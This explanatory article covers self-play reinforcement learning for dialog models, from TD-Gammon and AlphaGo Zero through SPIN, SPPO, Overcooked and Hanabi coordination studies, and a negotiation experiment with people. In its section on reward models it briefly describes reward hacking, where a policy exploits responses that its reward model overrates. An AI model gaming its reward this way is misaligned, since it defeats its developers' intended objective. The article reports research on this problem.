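# Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Dialog Models: How It Works and How It Fails

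## Training a conversational model on conversations with itself

In self-play reinforcement learning, a language model holds conversations with copies of itself, a scoring procedure rates those conversations, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rated behaviour more likely. The idea comes from game-playing programs, which became very strong at backgammon and Go by playing against themselves. Researchers have since applied it to dialog models, the language models behind chatbots, mainly because human-written conversations and prompts are costly and finite, while a model can keep generating conversations as long as there is money for computing.

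### Text, turns and rewards

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary; a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, write the probability of a response y to a prompt x as a product over its tokens:

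p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that turns a situation into probabilities for the next action. In a conversation, the situation is everything said so far, usually preceded by a role prompt that tells the model which participant it is and what that participant wants. A turn is what one participant says before another takes over. To make a model converse with itself, a program runs the same weights (the numbers inside the network that training changes) under two different role prompts and appends each new turn to a shared transcript.

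*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes reinforcement learning as a process in which a learner observes an input, produces an output, and receives a reward, a single number that indicates how good or bad the output was. Unlike in supervised learning, the learner is not given the correct output. For a language model, this means repeatedly sampling text, scoring it, and updating the weights. A copy of the model playing a seller might receive a reward of 1 if it closes the sale above its minimum price and 0 otherwise. Because this reward arrives only when the conversation is over, the algorithm must also work out which of the seller's turns deserve credit, a problem known as temporal credit assignment.

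Most of what people want from a conversation can't be measured as simply as a sale price, so developers usually train a second network, called a reward model, to score responses. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns scores r₁ and r₂ such that the probability of preferring the first is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the responses score 2 and 1, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the first about 73% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe: train a model that can follow user questions, collect preference data and fit a reward model to it, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

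A raw reward gives little indication of what to change, because a 6 is a good result on a prompt where the model normally gets 4 and a poor one where it normally gets 8. Algorithms therefore use the advantage, which is the difference between an output's reward and the expected reward. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu et al., 2025) computes it by sampling several answers to one query and subtracting their average reward from each answer's reward. Four answers with rewards of 2, 4, 6 and 8 have advantages of −3, −1, +1 and +3. The update makes the tokens of the last two answers more probable and those of the first two less probable, with a stronger effect when the advantage is further from zero.

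A reward model approximates human judgement, and a policy trained only to maximise its score tends to find responses that the reward model overrates, a failure called reward hacking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the common remedy, which is to subtract a penalty β · KL(π‖π_ref) from the reward. Here π is the policy in training, π_ref is a frozen reference model, usually the model as it was before this training, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far π's probabilities have moved from those of π_ref. In practice, programs estimate the penalty token by token as β times the difference in log-probability between π and π_ref. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4 and β = 0.05, each use of that token lowers the reward by 0.05 · ln 4, or about 0.07 points. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human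 Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent work omits the penalty.

### What backgammon and Go supplied

TD-Gammon, Tesauro's backgammon program, used a single neural network to estimate the expected outcome of any position. During training, the network chose the moves for both sides, each time taking the move with the best estimate for the player whose turn it was. After every move, the algorithm shifted the earlier estimates towards the newest one, and at the end of the game it shifted them towards the actual result. The network started with random weights, so it played randomly at first. Early games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human games, and Tesauro remarks that the method looked unlikely to produce any sensible learning.

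Within a few thousand games, the networks learned elementary tactics such as hitting exposed enemy pieces. After 200,000 games, the best network, given only the raw board, matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games. Later, stronger versions also received hand-designed features encoding concepts that expert players use, so they used some human knowledge, although they never imitated human moves. Version 2.1 finished a 40-game session one point behind Bill Robertie, a former world champion.

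AlphaGo Zero learned Go only from games against itself, starting with completely random play (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a network with two outputs, a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a search procedure runs 1,600 simulations of possible continuations, and the moves it selects are usually much better than those the network would select without it. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities better match the search's choices and its estimate better matches the eventual winner. The improved network then makes the next search stronger. After about three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the exact version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

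A comparison in the same paper explains much of the later enthusiasm for self-play. Silver and colleagues trained an identical network to predict the moves of human experts. This network predicted those moves better than the self-taught player did and improved faster at first, but the self-taught player was beating it within the first 24 hours of training and ended up stronger.

Dialog has no counterpart to two things that "Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" lists among what AlphaGo Zero was given: perfect knowledge of the rules, including the legal moves in every position, and a scoring procedure that always determines the winner. Even in Go, scoring required some thought, because ordinary human scoring is not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries. The researchers therefore used a formal scoring system for training. Because every game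 had a definite winner, they could also measure progress directly. A new network replaced the old one as the source of training games only if it won more than 55% of a 400-game match.

In conversation, any sentence is a legal move, no rule determines when the exchange is over, and two reasonable people can read the same transcript and disagree about how well it went. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) train one model to play every participant in a conversation. They cite AlphaGo as their inspiration but concede that dialog is far more open-ended. Silver and colleagues say that their approach applies most directly to zero-sum games of perfect information, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both sides can see everything. Few conversations fit that description, because speakers often want compatible things and each usually knows something the other does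 not. Developers therefore have to define a substitute for winning, and self-play will optimise whatever that substitute measures.

### What "without human data" means

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, dialog models almost never begin self-play with random weights. The phrase "without human data" normally refers only to the reinforcement stage.

The method of Kuba and colleagues is "data-free" in that the model sees no human prompts during reinforcement learning and writes the user's queries as well as the answers. But it starts from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a finished chat model. According to the model card for Meta's *Llama-3.2-1B*, which also covers the 3-billion-parameter version, pretraining used up to 9 trillion tokens of publicly available online data. Several further rounds followed, each with supervised fine-tuning (imitation of example answers), rejection sampling (keeping the best of several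 attempts) and direct preference optimisation (learning from pairs of better and worse answers). The reward also depends on human judgement. Kuba and colleagues score answers with a model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that the series draws on a collection of 40 million preference pairs, 26 million of them curated, with human supervision guiding language-model judges. The researchers also wrote the instructions the model follows to invent queries.

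Jiang and colleagues use a different set of human inputs. They start with the pretrained model Qwen-2.5-7B and apply supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Their roughly 3,200 training scenarios come from SOTOPIA, an environment of social role-plays that supplies the characters, their goals and their secrets, and the researchers keep up to two opening rounds of the prepared conversation. GPT-5 provides the reward by grading each participant on seven criteria that SOTOPIA's designers chose.

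In self-play, people contribute at an earlier stage or through the scoring. No person takes part in the training conversations, and in the stricter versions no person writes the prompts, but the model's vocabulary, its manners and the standard it is judged by all come from human text and human choices. This limits what a good result can prove. When a model becomes more persuasive or more helpful after self-play, the training may have taught it something new, or it may have increased how often the model does something it could already do after pretraining.

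*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) starts with two small networks that have random weights. The generator writes programs in a minimal programming language, and the learner is trained to predict the bytes those programs print. The researchers first considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict, but saw that it could get a high reward by mixing random bytes into an otherwise simple sequence. They settled on a reward that is high when training on a program's output would move the learner's weights in the direction they have recently been moving. Random bytes get a low reward because they don't move the weights in a consistent direction, and output the learner can already predict also gets a low reward.

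Neither network trains on natural data. The researchers use it only to choose settings such as the learning rate, by checking the learner's error on web text and DNA. Even so, the learner gets steadily better at predicting real text, images, speech and music as self-play continues, and improves much faster than when the programs come from a fixed random source. It also learns to reverse a string after seeing a few examples.

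This result is striking, but the models are far from being chatbots. They have fewer than 25 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as the model Kuba and colleagues use, and they do not converse. Cowsik and colleagues also explain why scale alone would not close the gap. They distinguish universal structure, such as copying and recursion, from contingent information, the facts of a particular world, and hold that this kind of self-play can generate only universal structure. English vocabulary is contingent, and no amount of computation on abstract programs will teach a model what "dog" means. A model that is to talk with people must get such information from people at some point.

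### Other methods called self-play

The name also covers several techniques that work quite differently, and results from one do not carry over to another.

The simplest method is to have a model chat with itself and use the transcripts as examples to imitate. *GEITje 7B Ultra (2024)*, which describes a Dutch chat model, prompted GPT-4 to play both user and assistant, with a variety of personas for the user, and obtained 192,598 conversations for supervised fine-tuning. GPT-4's weights did not change, and the Dutch model received no reward signal indicating which conversations had gone well.

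Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), introduced by Chen and colleagues, uses a set of prompts with reference answers. In each round, the previous version of the model answers the prompts, and the new version learns to raise the probability of the reference answer relative to the old model's answer. In one example, the prompt asks how commuters in Southampton mostly travel. The reference answer includes a disclaimer about having no current data and names the bus as the main mode historically, while the model's own answer gives exact percentages. Training favours the reference answer. With 50,000 examples, the method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on a set of standard benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. It uses no reward model, and it has a built-in end point because Chen and colleagues prove that the optimum is reached when the model's answers have the same distribution as the reference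 answers. The model can therefore match its references, but the training objective does not push it to surpass them. Chen and colleagues call these references human, though they took them from UltraChat, the dataset of *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations (2023)*, whose conversations were generated by ChatGPT.

Self-play preference optimisation, or SPPO, needs no reference answers. In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) take 60,000 existing prompts, have the model write several answers to each, and use a small preference model of 0.4 billion parameters to estimate how often each answer would beat the others. Training then raises the probability of answers that win more than half the time. The theory treats this as a game between two policies, where each one's payoff is its chance of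 being preferred. The two chances add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum, which is strategically equivalent to zero-sum. The aim is an equilibrium, here a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. The advantage over an ordinary reward model is that SPPO can handle preferences that run in circles, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no assignment of single scores can represent. A later variant, *S-SPPO* (2026), argues that the original ignores how close two answers are in meaning when deciding how much a win should count, and corrects for this.

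In both SPIN and SPPO, a copy of the model competes with it by answering the same prompt. In self-play reinforcement learning for dialog, the copy is the other participant in the conversation, and each side responds to what the other says. Every weight update changes both sides in the same way, so the model's next conversations are with a changed partner.

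## What self-play optimises, and whether the gains carry over to people

How much a model can learn from a partner that changes along with it depends on how the two sides' rewards relate. In zero-sum games such as backgammon and Go, the two sides' rewards are exact opposites. In cooperative games, all players receive the same reward, as when two people carrying a sofa downstairs either both succeed or both fail. Most conversations are mixed games, where the two sides' interests partly overlap. For example, a buyer and a seller both lose if a worthwhile sale falls through, but they want different prices.

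An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) points out that self-play finds an equilibrium if it converges at all, because training settles only when the policy has no better reply to its own copy. This holds for cooperative and mixed games as well as zero-sum ones. Reaching an equilibrium doesn't by itself show how well the policy will do with or against someone who took no part in the training.

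### The zero-sum guarantee

Suppose that strategies p\* and q\* form an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, and that the first player receives v on average when both players use them. The second player cannot gain by abandoning q\*. Since any gain for the second player would be a loss for the first, no strategy q can push the first player's average payoff u below v:

u(p\*, q) ≥ u(p\*, q\*) = v, for every q.

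The argument holds for any opponent, human or machine, regardless of skill or habits. A policy that has reached p\* through self-play therefore has an expected payoff of at least v even against an opponent it has never played. In a game like Go, with colours assigned at random, this means it loses no more often than it wins.

The guarantee covers only the minimum payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play each move a third of the time. Against someone who always plays rock, it breaks even on average, although always playing paper would win every round.

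Self-play may also fail to reach the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, if each new policy is the best reply to the latest copy, a policy that plays rock is replaced by one that plays paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats its predecessor in every round, so a chart of results against the previous version would show constant progress, even though the fourth policy is identical to the first. A neural network changes its policy in smaller steps, but it can cycle in the same way because each update shifts it towards the move that beats its current mixture of moves.

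A standard fix is to train each new policy against all past versions. Paper still follows rock. Against a history of half rock and half paper, paper scores +0.5 on average, scissors 0 and rock −0.5, so the next policy plays paper again. With one rock and two papers in the history, scissors ties with paper at +1/3 and soon overtakes it. The runs of each move grow longer, but the shares of the three moves in the history approach one third each. The average over all versions is therefore the safe strategy, while the newest version alone remains easy to beat. Strouse, McKee and colleagues, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), cite this cycling as the reason competitive agents train with past checkpoints (saved earlier versions).

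### Why the guarantee fails when interests overlap

The proof depends on one player's gain being the other's loss. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small game trees to show what can happen when this isn't true. In the competitive game, a program picks the branch where it expects 3 points against a perfect opponent. The human opponent makes a mistake, and the program gets 7. In the cooperative game, the program picks the branch where a perfect partner would earn them 8 points each. The human partner makes a mistake, and both get 1, the worst result in the tree.

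Self-play can teach a model a strategy that works with copies of itself but fails with people, even when neither player makes a mistake. Suppose two players divide ten points by each writing down a demand. If the demands add up to ten or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. Demands of 7 and 3 are an equilibrium, because either player would lose points by asking for more or less. So are 5 and 5, and every other exact division. Two copies that have learned to give the first speaker 7 will do well together. But if one of them speaks first to a person who expects half, it demands 7, the person demands 5, and both get nothing.

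A game with no conflict at all can fail just as badly. A speaker sees either a cup or a key, each equally likely, and may say "cup" or "key". A listener who cannot see the object has to name it, and both score 1 if the answer is right. Two codes work perfectly, the ordinary one and the one that swaps the words:

| | Listener uses the ordinary code | Listener uses the swapped code |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker uses the ordinary code | 1 | 0 |
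| Speaker uses the swapped code | 0 | 1 |

Since the speaker and listener are copies of one model, training soon leads them to one of the two cells with a reward of 1. The reward is the same in both, so it doesn't favour the code people use over the swapped one. Copies that settle on the swapped code score 1 with each other but 0 with people.

If the speaker uses the ordinary code with probability p and the listener with probability q, the expected score is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Raising p changes the score at a rate of 2q − 1, which is positive when q is above one half and negative when it is below. Each side therefore moves towards the code that the other already uses more often. Networks with random weights start near one half, so chance decides which code wins. A pretrained language model might start at 0.95, where its copies already score 0.905 and further training reinforces ordinary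 English. Pretraining thus steers self-play towards the code people use wherever human text contains a clear convention. It helps much less when a task needs a convention that text does not settle, such as the hidden meaning of a hint in a card game.

### Partner overfitting in kitchens and card games

Researchers first measured this problem in games with little or no language. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it in a dish, and both receive 20 points for each soup. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and used half of the games to train an imitation model, a network that copies human play. They trained some agents by self-play and others with this model as their partner. Then 60 people recruited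 online each played with one type of agent.

The agents trained with the imitation model outscored the self-play agents in three kitchens and roughly matched them in the other two. In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only one of the two pots, and they waited for the person to deliver soup from it while the person was filling the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents acted as if all traffic on a given stretch moved in one direction, and they kept colliding with the person until the person gave way.

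The gap was smaller with real people than with simulated ones, and Carroll and colleagues suspect that the participants learned the agents' habits and adapted to them. A pair can therefore get a respectable joint score in a human trial even when the person does all the adapting.

Hanabi, a cooperative card game, is closer to conversation. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and use a limited supply of hints about colour or rank to help one another build five coloured stacks, worth up to 25 points in total. Because hints are scarce, good players attach extra meaning to them. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with one self-play method, varying the random starting weights and the shape of the network. Agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with copies of themselves, but only 2.52 when paired with one of the others, a test called cross-play. One agent hinted at the fifth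 colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

### Shuffled labels and varied partners

A game with ten levers illustrates Other-Play, the remedy that Hu and colleagues propose. Two strangers each pull one lever and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Copies trained together settle on one of the nine and score 1. Strangers who each pull one of the nine have no way to agree on which, so they match one time in nine and average 0.11. If they both notice that only one lever is worth 0.9 and pull that one, they score 0.9 every time. Copies trained by ordinary self-play never choose it, because they score more by matching on one of the other nine.

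Ordinary self-play maximises J(π¹, π²), the expected score when the two halves of a jointly trained policy play together. Other-Play maximises the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)), where φ is a randomly chosen symmetry, a relabelling of situations and actions that leaves the game unchanged. In Hanabi, the program shuffles the colours separately for each player during training. One player's blue may be the other's red, so the players can't give a particular colour a secret meaning.

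Other-Play raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Among agents also trained to predict which of their cards were playable, it raised the score from 17.65 to 22.07. Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with their best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. The participants averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and they lost all their lives in 45% and 85% of those games, respectively. The same self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting weights, so scoring well with independently trained agents is weak evidence that an agent will play well with people.

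Other-Play removes only conventions that depend on arbitrary labels. One agent learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and shuffling the colours cannot prevent this. The designer also has to list the symmetries in advance, although *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn them, including equivalences that go beyond relabelling.

A deeper problem for dialog is that Other-Play can discard the meanings words already have. In the cup-and-key game, swapping the two words counts as a symmetry, so Other-Play would pair the model with a swapped partner half the time, and no code could score above 0.5. Hu and colleagues deliberately study problems in which strangers share no meaningful labels, but people who speak the same language share thousands, and a dialog model needs to keep them.

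Strouse and colleagues vary the partners instead, with a method they call Fictitious Co-Play. They train 32 Overcooked agents by self-play from different random starting weights, so that each learns its own way of playing. They save each agent at three stages: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. They then freeze these versions and train a new agent to cooperate with partners sampled from them. Because the partners no longer learn, the new agent has to adapt to them.

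In a study with 114 people, participants delivered more soup with this agent than with a self-play agent or an agent trained alongside an imitation of people, and they also preferred it as a partner. The less skilled partners were essential to training. When Strouse and colleagues trained the agent only with fully trained partners, deliveries with a simulated human fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game, whereas raising the number of partners from 32 to 128 increased deliveries only to 10.8. Carroll and colleagues had thought it unlikely that their imitation model helped only by exposing the agent to more varied situations. The later result makes that explanation more plausible, since training with varied partners and no human data worked better than training with the imitation model.

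Varied training partners help only if some of them resemble the eventual partner. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who wants to make tomato soup in a kitchen where onion soup is the best way to score. The agent has trained only with partners that pursued points, so it ignores the person's moves and spoils the soup by mixing onions with the tomatoes. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports better results with partners trained to follow deliberately different conventions. In a test with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, the resulting agent was the only one of four to beat the average score people achieve with an expert human partner.

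Training with varied partners has worked less well in Hanabi. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues fitted bots to 101,096 two-player games between people and used them as stand-ins for human partners. With these bots, a plain self-play agent averaged 10.16 points, an Other-Play agent 13.91, and a Fictitious Co-Play agent, which had trained with 144 saved partners, 14.01. The bots averaged 22.76 when paired with themselves. An Off-Belief Learning agent scored 21.04 with the bots, without training on human data. Off-Belief Learning trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if a fixed reference policy had made them, which leaves little room for private meanings. These results suggest that a varied pool of partners works better for sharing a kitchen than for interpreting messages, and dialog is more like interpreting messages.

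Large language models can write programs for these games that cooperate with unfamiliar partners better than self-play agents do. On one layout of Overcooked V2, a later version of the benchmark, self-play agents score 172 with their own copies and 36 with independently trained ones. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the rules and asked them to write a program that would cooperate well with unknown partners. The models could test their drafts only in self-play. Programs that Fable 5.1 wrote in separate sessions scored 200 with their own copies and 196 with each other.

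The language models' weights stayed fixed in this experiment, so their compatible conventions came from prior knowledge and the instruction to suit a stranger, not from training on a reward. The partners were all programs, though in Hanabi some were bots fitted to human games. However, *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) finds that language models often fail to choose consistently when a game offers several sensible ways to coordinate.

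### Deal or No Deal: a language model trained with copies and tested with people

*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) was an early test of self-play with a language model. It used Deal or No Deal, a negotiation game from a 2017 study by Lewis and colleagues, where self-play had made the agents' language drift away from ordinary English. Two players divide five to seven objects (books, hats and balls). Each has a private list of what every type of object is worth and can score at most 10 points. They exchange messages until one submits a private proposal stating what it will take, and the other must then submit one too. If the two proposals together account for every object exactly once, each player receives what it claimed. Otherwise both get zero.

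If the objects bring the first player X points and the second player Y, the first player's reward is X + λY and the second player's is Y + λX. With λ = 0, each player is rewarded only for its own points, but both lose if they fail to agree, so the game is mixed. With λ = 1, both receive the total and the game is cooperative. With λ = −1, each receives its lead over the other and the game is zero-sum. All three games can therefore use the same rules and vocabulary.

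For each setting, the researchers had GPT-3.5 play 500 games against itself. They then fine-tuned the model to imitate the dialogues of players who scored above the average, and repeated the whole procedure for up to ten rounds. This method, filtered imitation, is a simple relative of policy-gradient training. Policy-gradient training weights each dialogue by its advantage, while filtering in effect gives a weight of 1 to dialogues above the average and 0 to the rest.

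The researchers then invited 60 online workers to play the mixed and cooperative games with successive versions of the model, offering them a bonus for every point, and collected 1,175 dialogues.

| | With a copy, before | With a copy, after | With people, before | With people, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed game: average score | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Mixed game: deals completed | 6.8% | 96.4% | 13.3% | 76.5% |
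| Cooperative game: average score | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| Cooperative game: deals completed | 6.8% | 91.0% | 32.7% | 64.0% |

The deal rates in the "after" columns come from the tenth round. The cooperative score of 11.6 with people is a peak from an earlier round, before the model's results with people began to decline. GPT-4, which the researchers did not train, scored 4.3 with a copy of itself in the mixed game and 8.8 in the cooperative one, so the trained GPT-3.5 outscored a stronger model. The untrained GPT-3.5 did much better with people than with itself in the cooperative game because people steered it, for example by suggesting what to propose.

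#### More deals, not better deals

These gains are large, and most of them carried over to people, but what the model learned is less impressive. At the start, it submitted invalid proposals, invented objects and forgot what its own objects were worth, and only about one game in fifteen ended in a deal. The average score was 0.4, so a player who earned even one point was above average. The first round of training therefore taught the model to imitate almost any dialogue that led to a valid deal, whether the terms were good or bad.

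In the mixed game between copies, the rounded averages imply between 5 and 6.6 points per completed deal before training and about 6 afterwards. The total rose roughly fourteenfold mainly because most games ended in a deal after training.

Liao and colleagues checked this by correlating the number of training rounds with the score. In the mixed game with people, the correlation was 0.29 across all games and −0.04 without the games that ended in no deal. Later versions of the model closed more deals with people but got no more out of each one. When two copies of the model played each other, excluding the games without a deal lowered the correlation only from 0.44 to 0.34. The model therefore learned to get somewhat more out of each deal with itself, but this improvement did not carry over to people.

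The calculation may hide some improvement in bargaining, because it compares only completed deals, and the untrained model completed so few that they may have come from unusually easy games. Other figures still support the researchers' reading. A deal is Pareto-optimal if no other division would give one player more without giving the other less. After training, only 49% of mixed games and 38% of cooperative games with people ended in such a deal, compared with 89.6% of cooperative games between copies of the model.

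The model also made far fewer errors after training. It had broken the format rules in 14% of mixed games and 56% of cooperative ones, and training cut this to less than 1%. The share of messages that misstated the model's own values, proposed an impossible division or contradicted what the players had agreed fell from 27% to 6% in the mixed game and from 24% to 4% in the cooperative one. GPT-4 labelled the messages, and its labels matched the researchers' on 92% of the 100 messages they checked by hand. In this game, at least, a model can learn to make more accurate statements while pursuing its own points.

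The style of the dialogues depended on the reward. In the mixed game, they became shorter and their vocabulary shrank. Liao and colleagues suggest that long arguments tended to end without a deal, so the filter removed them. In the cooperative game, the dialogues became much longer and the vocabulary held steady or grew, as the copies told each other exactly what every object was worth. Long messages were no problem for a copy, but people sometimes did not read them to the end, and some deals failed as a result. Liao and colleagues attribute these failures partly to human error and partly to the model's inefficient communication. The long messages also resemble the habits of the Overcooked agents, which suited a partner that behaved as they did.

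A few hundred examples could replace much of the self-play. After fine-tuning on 300 successful games between people, GPT-3.5 scored 4.8 with people in the mixed game before any self-play and 5.7 after two rounds. When it started from mixed games written by GPT-4 instead, its score rose from 4.2 to 5.8 after two rounds, then fell to 3.6 after the third. Much of what the untrained model learned in ten rounds of self-play was therefore how to play the game at all.

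#### The failure in the zero-sum game

Training failed in the only setting with a theoretical guarantee. Copies of the model reached agreement with each other more and more often, but the model did no better against GPT-4, and in preliminary trials about 95% of its games with people ended without a deal.

Liao and colleagues found that the model had learned to invert its proposals. This is the same swapped code as in the cup-and-key game, although this model had been trained on a great deal of English. Suppose there are three books, two hats and a ball, and the players agree that the model will take two books and the ball. The model should propose that share, and its partner should propose one book and two hats. The trained model instead proposed its partner's share. When a copy of the model did the same, the two proposals still added up to the full set, so the game accepted them, even though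 each side received the share meant for the other. When the partner was a person who followed the instructions, both proposals claimed one book and two hats, and the deal failed.

This result is consistent with the theorem. A player who always claims every object can never score below zero in this game, because either the proposals clash and both players get nothing, or the other player has claimed nothing. Refusing to share is therefore an equilibrium strategy with a guaranteed value of zero, and the theorem does not guarantee a higher one. Few games also passed the filter for positive scores. The researchers added games that ended in a valid agreement with a score of zero, but successful examples were still so rare that a peculiar habit in some of them could spread. They conclude that self-play needs a starting model that already succeeds fairly often by acceptable means.

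#### Why did the cooperative game go better than expected?

Liao and colleagues expected trouble in the cooperative game because of earlier work on cooperation, and they offer several hypotheses for why they saw little. Ten rounds may have been too few for the model to overfit to its own copy. Better language models may also be less susceptible to the harmful effects of self-play, because fine-tuning can bring out abilities that the training games do not contain. Finally, a pretrained model has been trained on text from many writers and can imitate different people in different contexts, so playing against itself may be more like playing against a varied population.

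The researchers did not test these hypotheses separately. Cooperative scores with people declined before the tenth round, which fits the first hypothesis because overfitting may have begun then. The same pretrained model learned the inverted proposals within the same number of rounds, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the other two hypotheses.

### Human tests since 2025

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 repeat this experiment's most informative step, which is to train a dialog model by self-play and then let people talk to it. Similar recent work usually replaces either the self-play or the people.

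Liao and colleagues thought better bargaining might require something stronger than filtered imitation, and two negotiation studies partly support this. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that learned to bargain from rewards based on the economic result of each deal. It obtained more than twice the reward of much larger models, including a version of GPT-5.4. It also performed well against stronger counterparties that it had not faced in training, though these were language models rather than people.

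*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), which trains sellers by reinforcement learning but not by self-play, reports the number of deals separately from their quality. For a model of 2.3 billion parameters, the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 93.9% to 90.9%, while the seller's average utility per deal rose from 0.469 to 0.496, so the overall score hardly changed. The overall score alone would be misleading both for this model and for GPT-3.5, whose score rose sharply while its deals with people got no better.

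*Stop Training Against Soft Users* (2026) uses self-play to train a system to steer a conversation towards a goal while the simulated user also changes. The system's success rate and reward rise from round to round. People checked the labels that language models had assigned, including judgements of whether the simulated user was behaving rationally in 100 conversations. Their ratings agreed well with the automatic ones, which supports the scoring but doesn't show how the system would perform with a human user.

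Fluent English may not be enough for self-play gains to carry over to people. When two people repeatedly describe the same things to each other, their descriptions become shorter and more stable as they form shared conventions. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) compares pairs of people, pairs of models and mixed pairs on this kind of task, and finds that conventions form in the first two kinds of pair but not in the mixed pairs. The models were general-purpose chat models without special self-play training, so the mismatch can exist before self-play begins.

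*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative recent trial with people. The researchers trained copies of one 3-billion-parameter assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a chat model prompted to act as a user. The other was the same chat model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Two judge models scored every conversation.

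Both assistants earned higher reward as training went on. The researchers then asked 283 people to talk to the assistants and say which they preferred. People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the untrained assistant in 50.6% of comparisons, with a margin of error of 4.2 points, so there was no detectable gain. The assistant trained with the fitted simulator was preferred in 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% of comparisons with the one trained with the role-playing model.

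Suh and colleagues attribute the difference to the behaviour of role-playing models, whose messages tend to be cooperative, well organised and predictable, whereas people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. On a benchmark built from real users' requests, the gap between the two trained assistants was largest in creative writing and role-play, and not statistically significant in mathematics and coding, where many tasks have a correct answer. Giving the role-playing model varied personas narrowed the gap but did not close it. Using a larger role-playing model had no clear benefit, but using a larger fitted simulator raised the trained assistant's win rate against its untrained version from 68.4% to 75.0% on the same benchmark.

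The simulated user here was a separate model that did not learn, so this was not strict self-play. But the user in self-play is also a chat model with a role prompt, so it probably shares the faults of the simulator that brought no gain with people when the assistant was trained with it. These faults may be worse in self-play, because the user changes together with the assistant and no human data keeps its behaviour close to that of real people.

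Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulators it had not trained with. The assistants trained with role-playing models did much worse with the fitted simulator, while the assistant trained with the fitted simulator still did well with the role-playing models. This kind of cross-play costs far less than a study with people, and here it revealed the same weakness as the human trial.

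## One model in every role: from conversation to weight update

In strict self-play, the model being trained also plays the user, so both sides' words feed into the same weight update. In "One Model, All Roles", Jiang and colleagues apply this to conversations between two or more participants and call their method OMAR.

### One training step

In one of their scenarios, Sophia wants to sell apples for $2.00 a pound and Mia wants to buy them for $1.50. Each has a role prompt with her goal, her background and a secret, and the same model speaks for both. In symbols, participant i's turn is

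yᵢᵗ = f(cᵗ, pᵢ),

where f is the model, cᵗ is the shared history at turn t, and pᵢ is the role prompt.

All participants speak at once, and a program adds their turns to the history before anyone can react. If Sophia asks how many apples Mia needs while Mia is asking about delivery, both answers come one turn later. Real conversations rarely work like this, and Jiang and colleagues list it among their limitations. They accept it because they can then generate all the turns in parallel and group the participants who are still active into one training batch.

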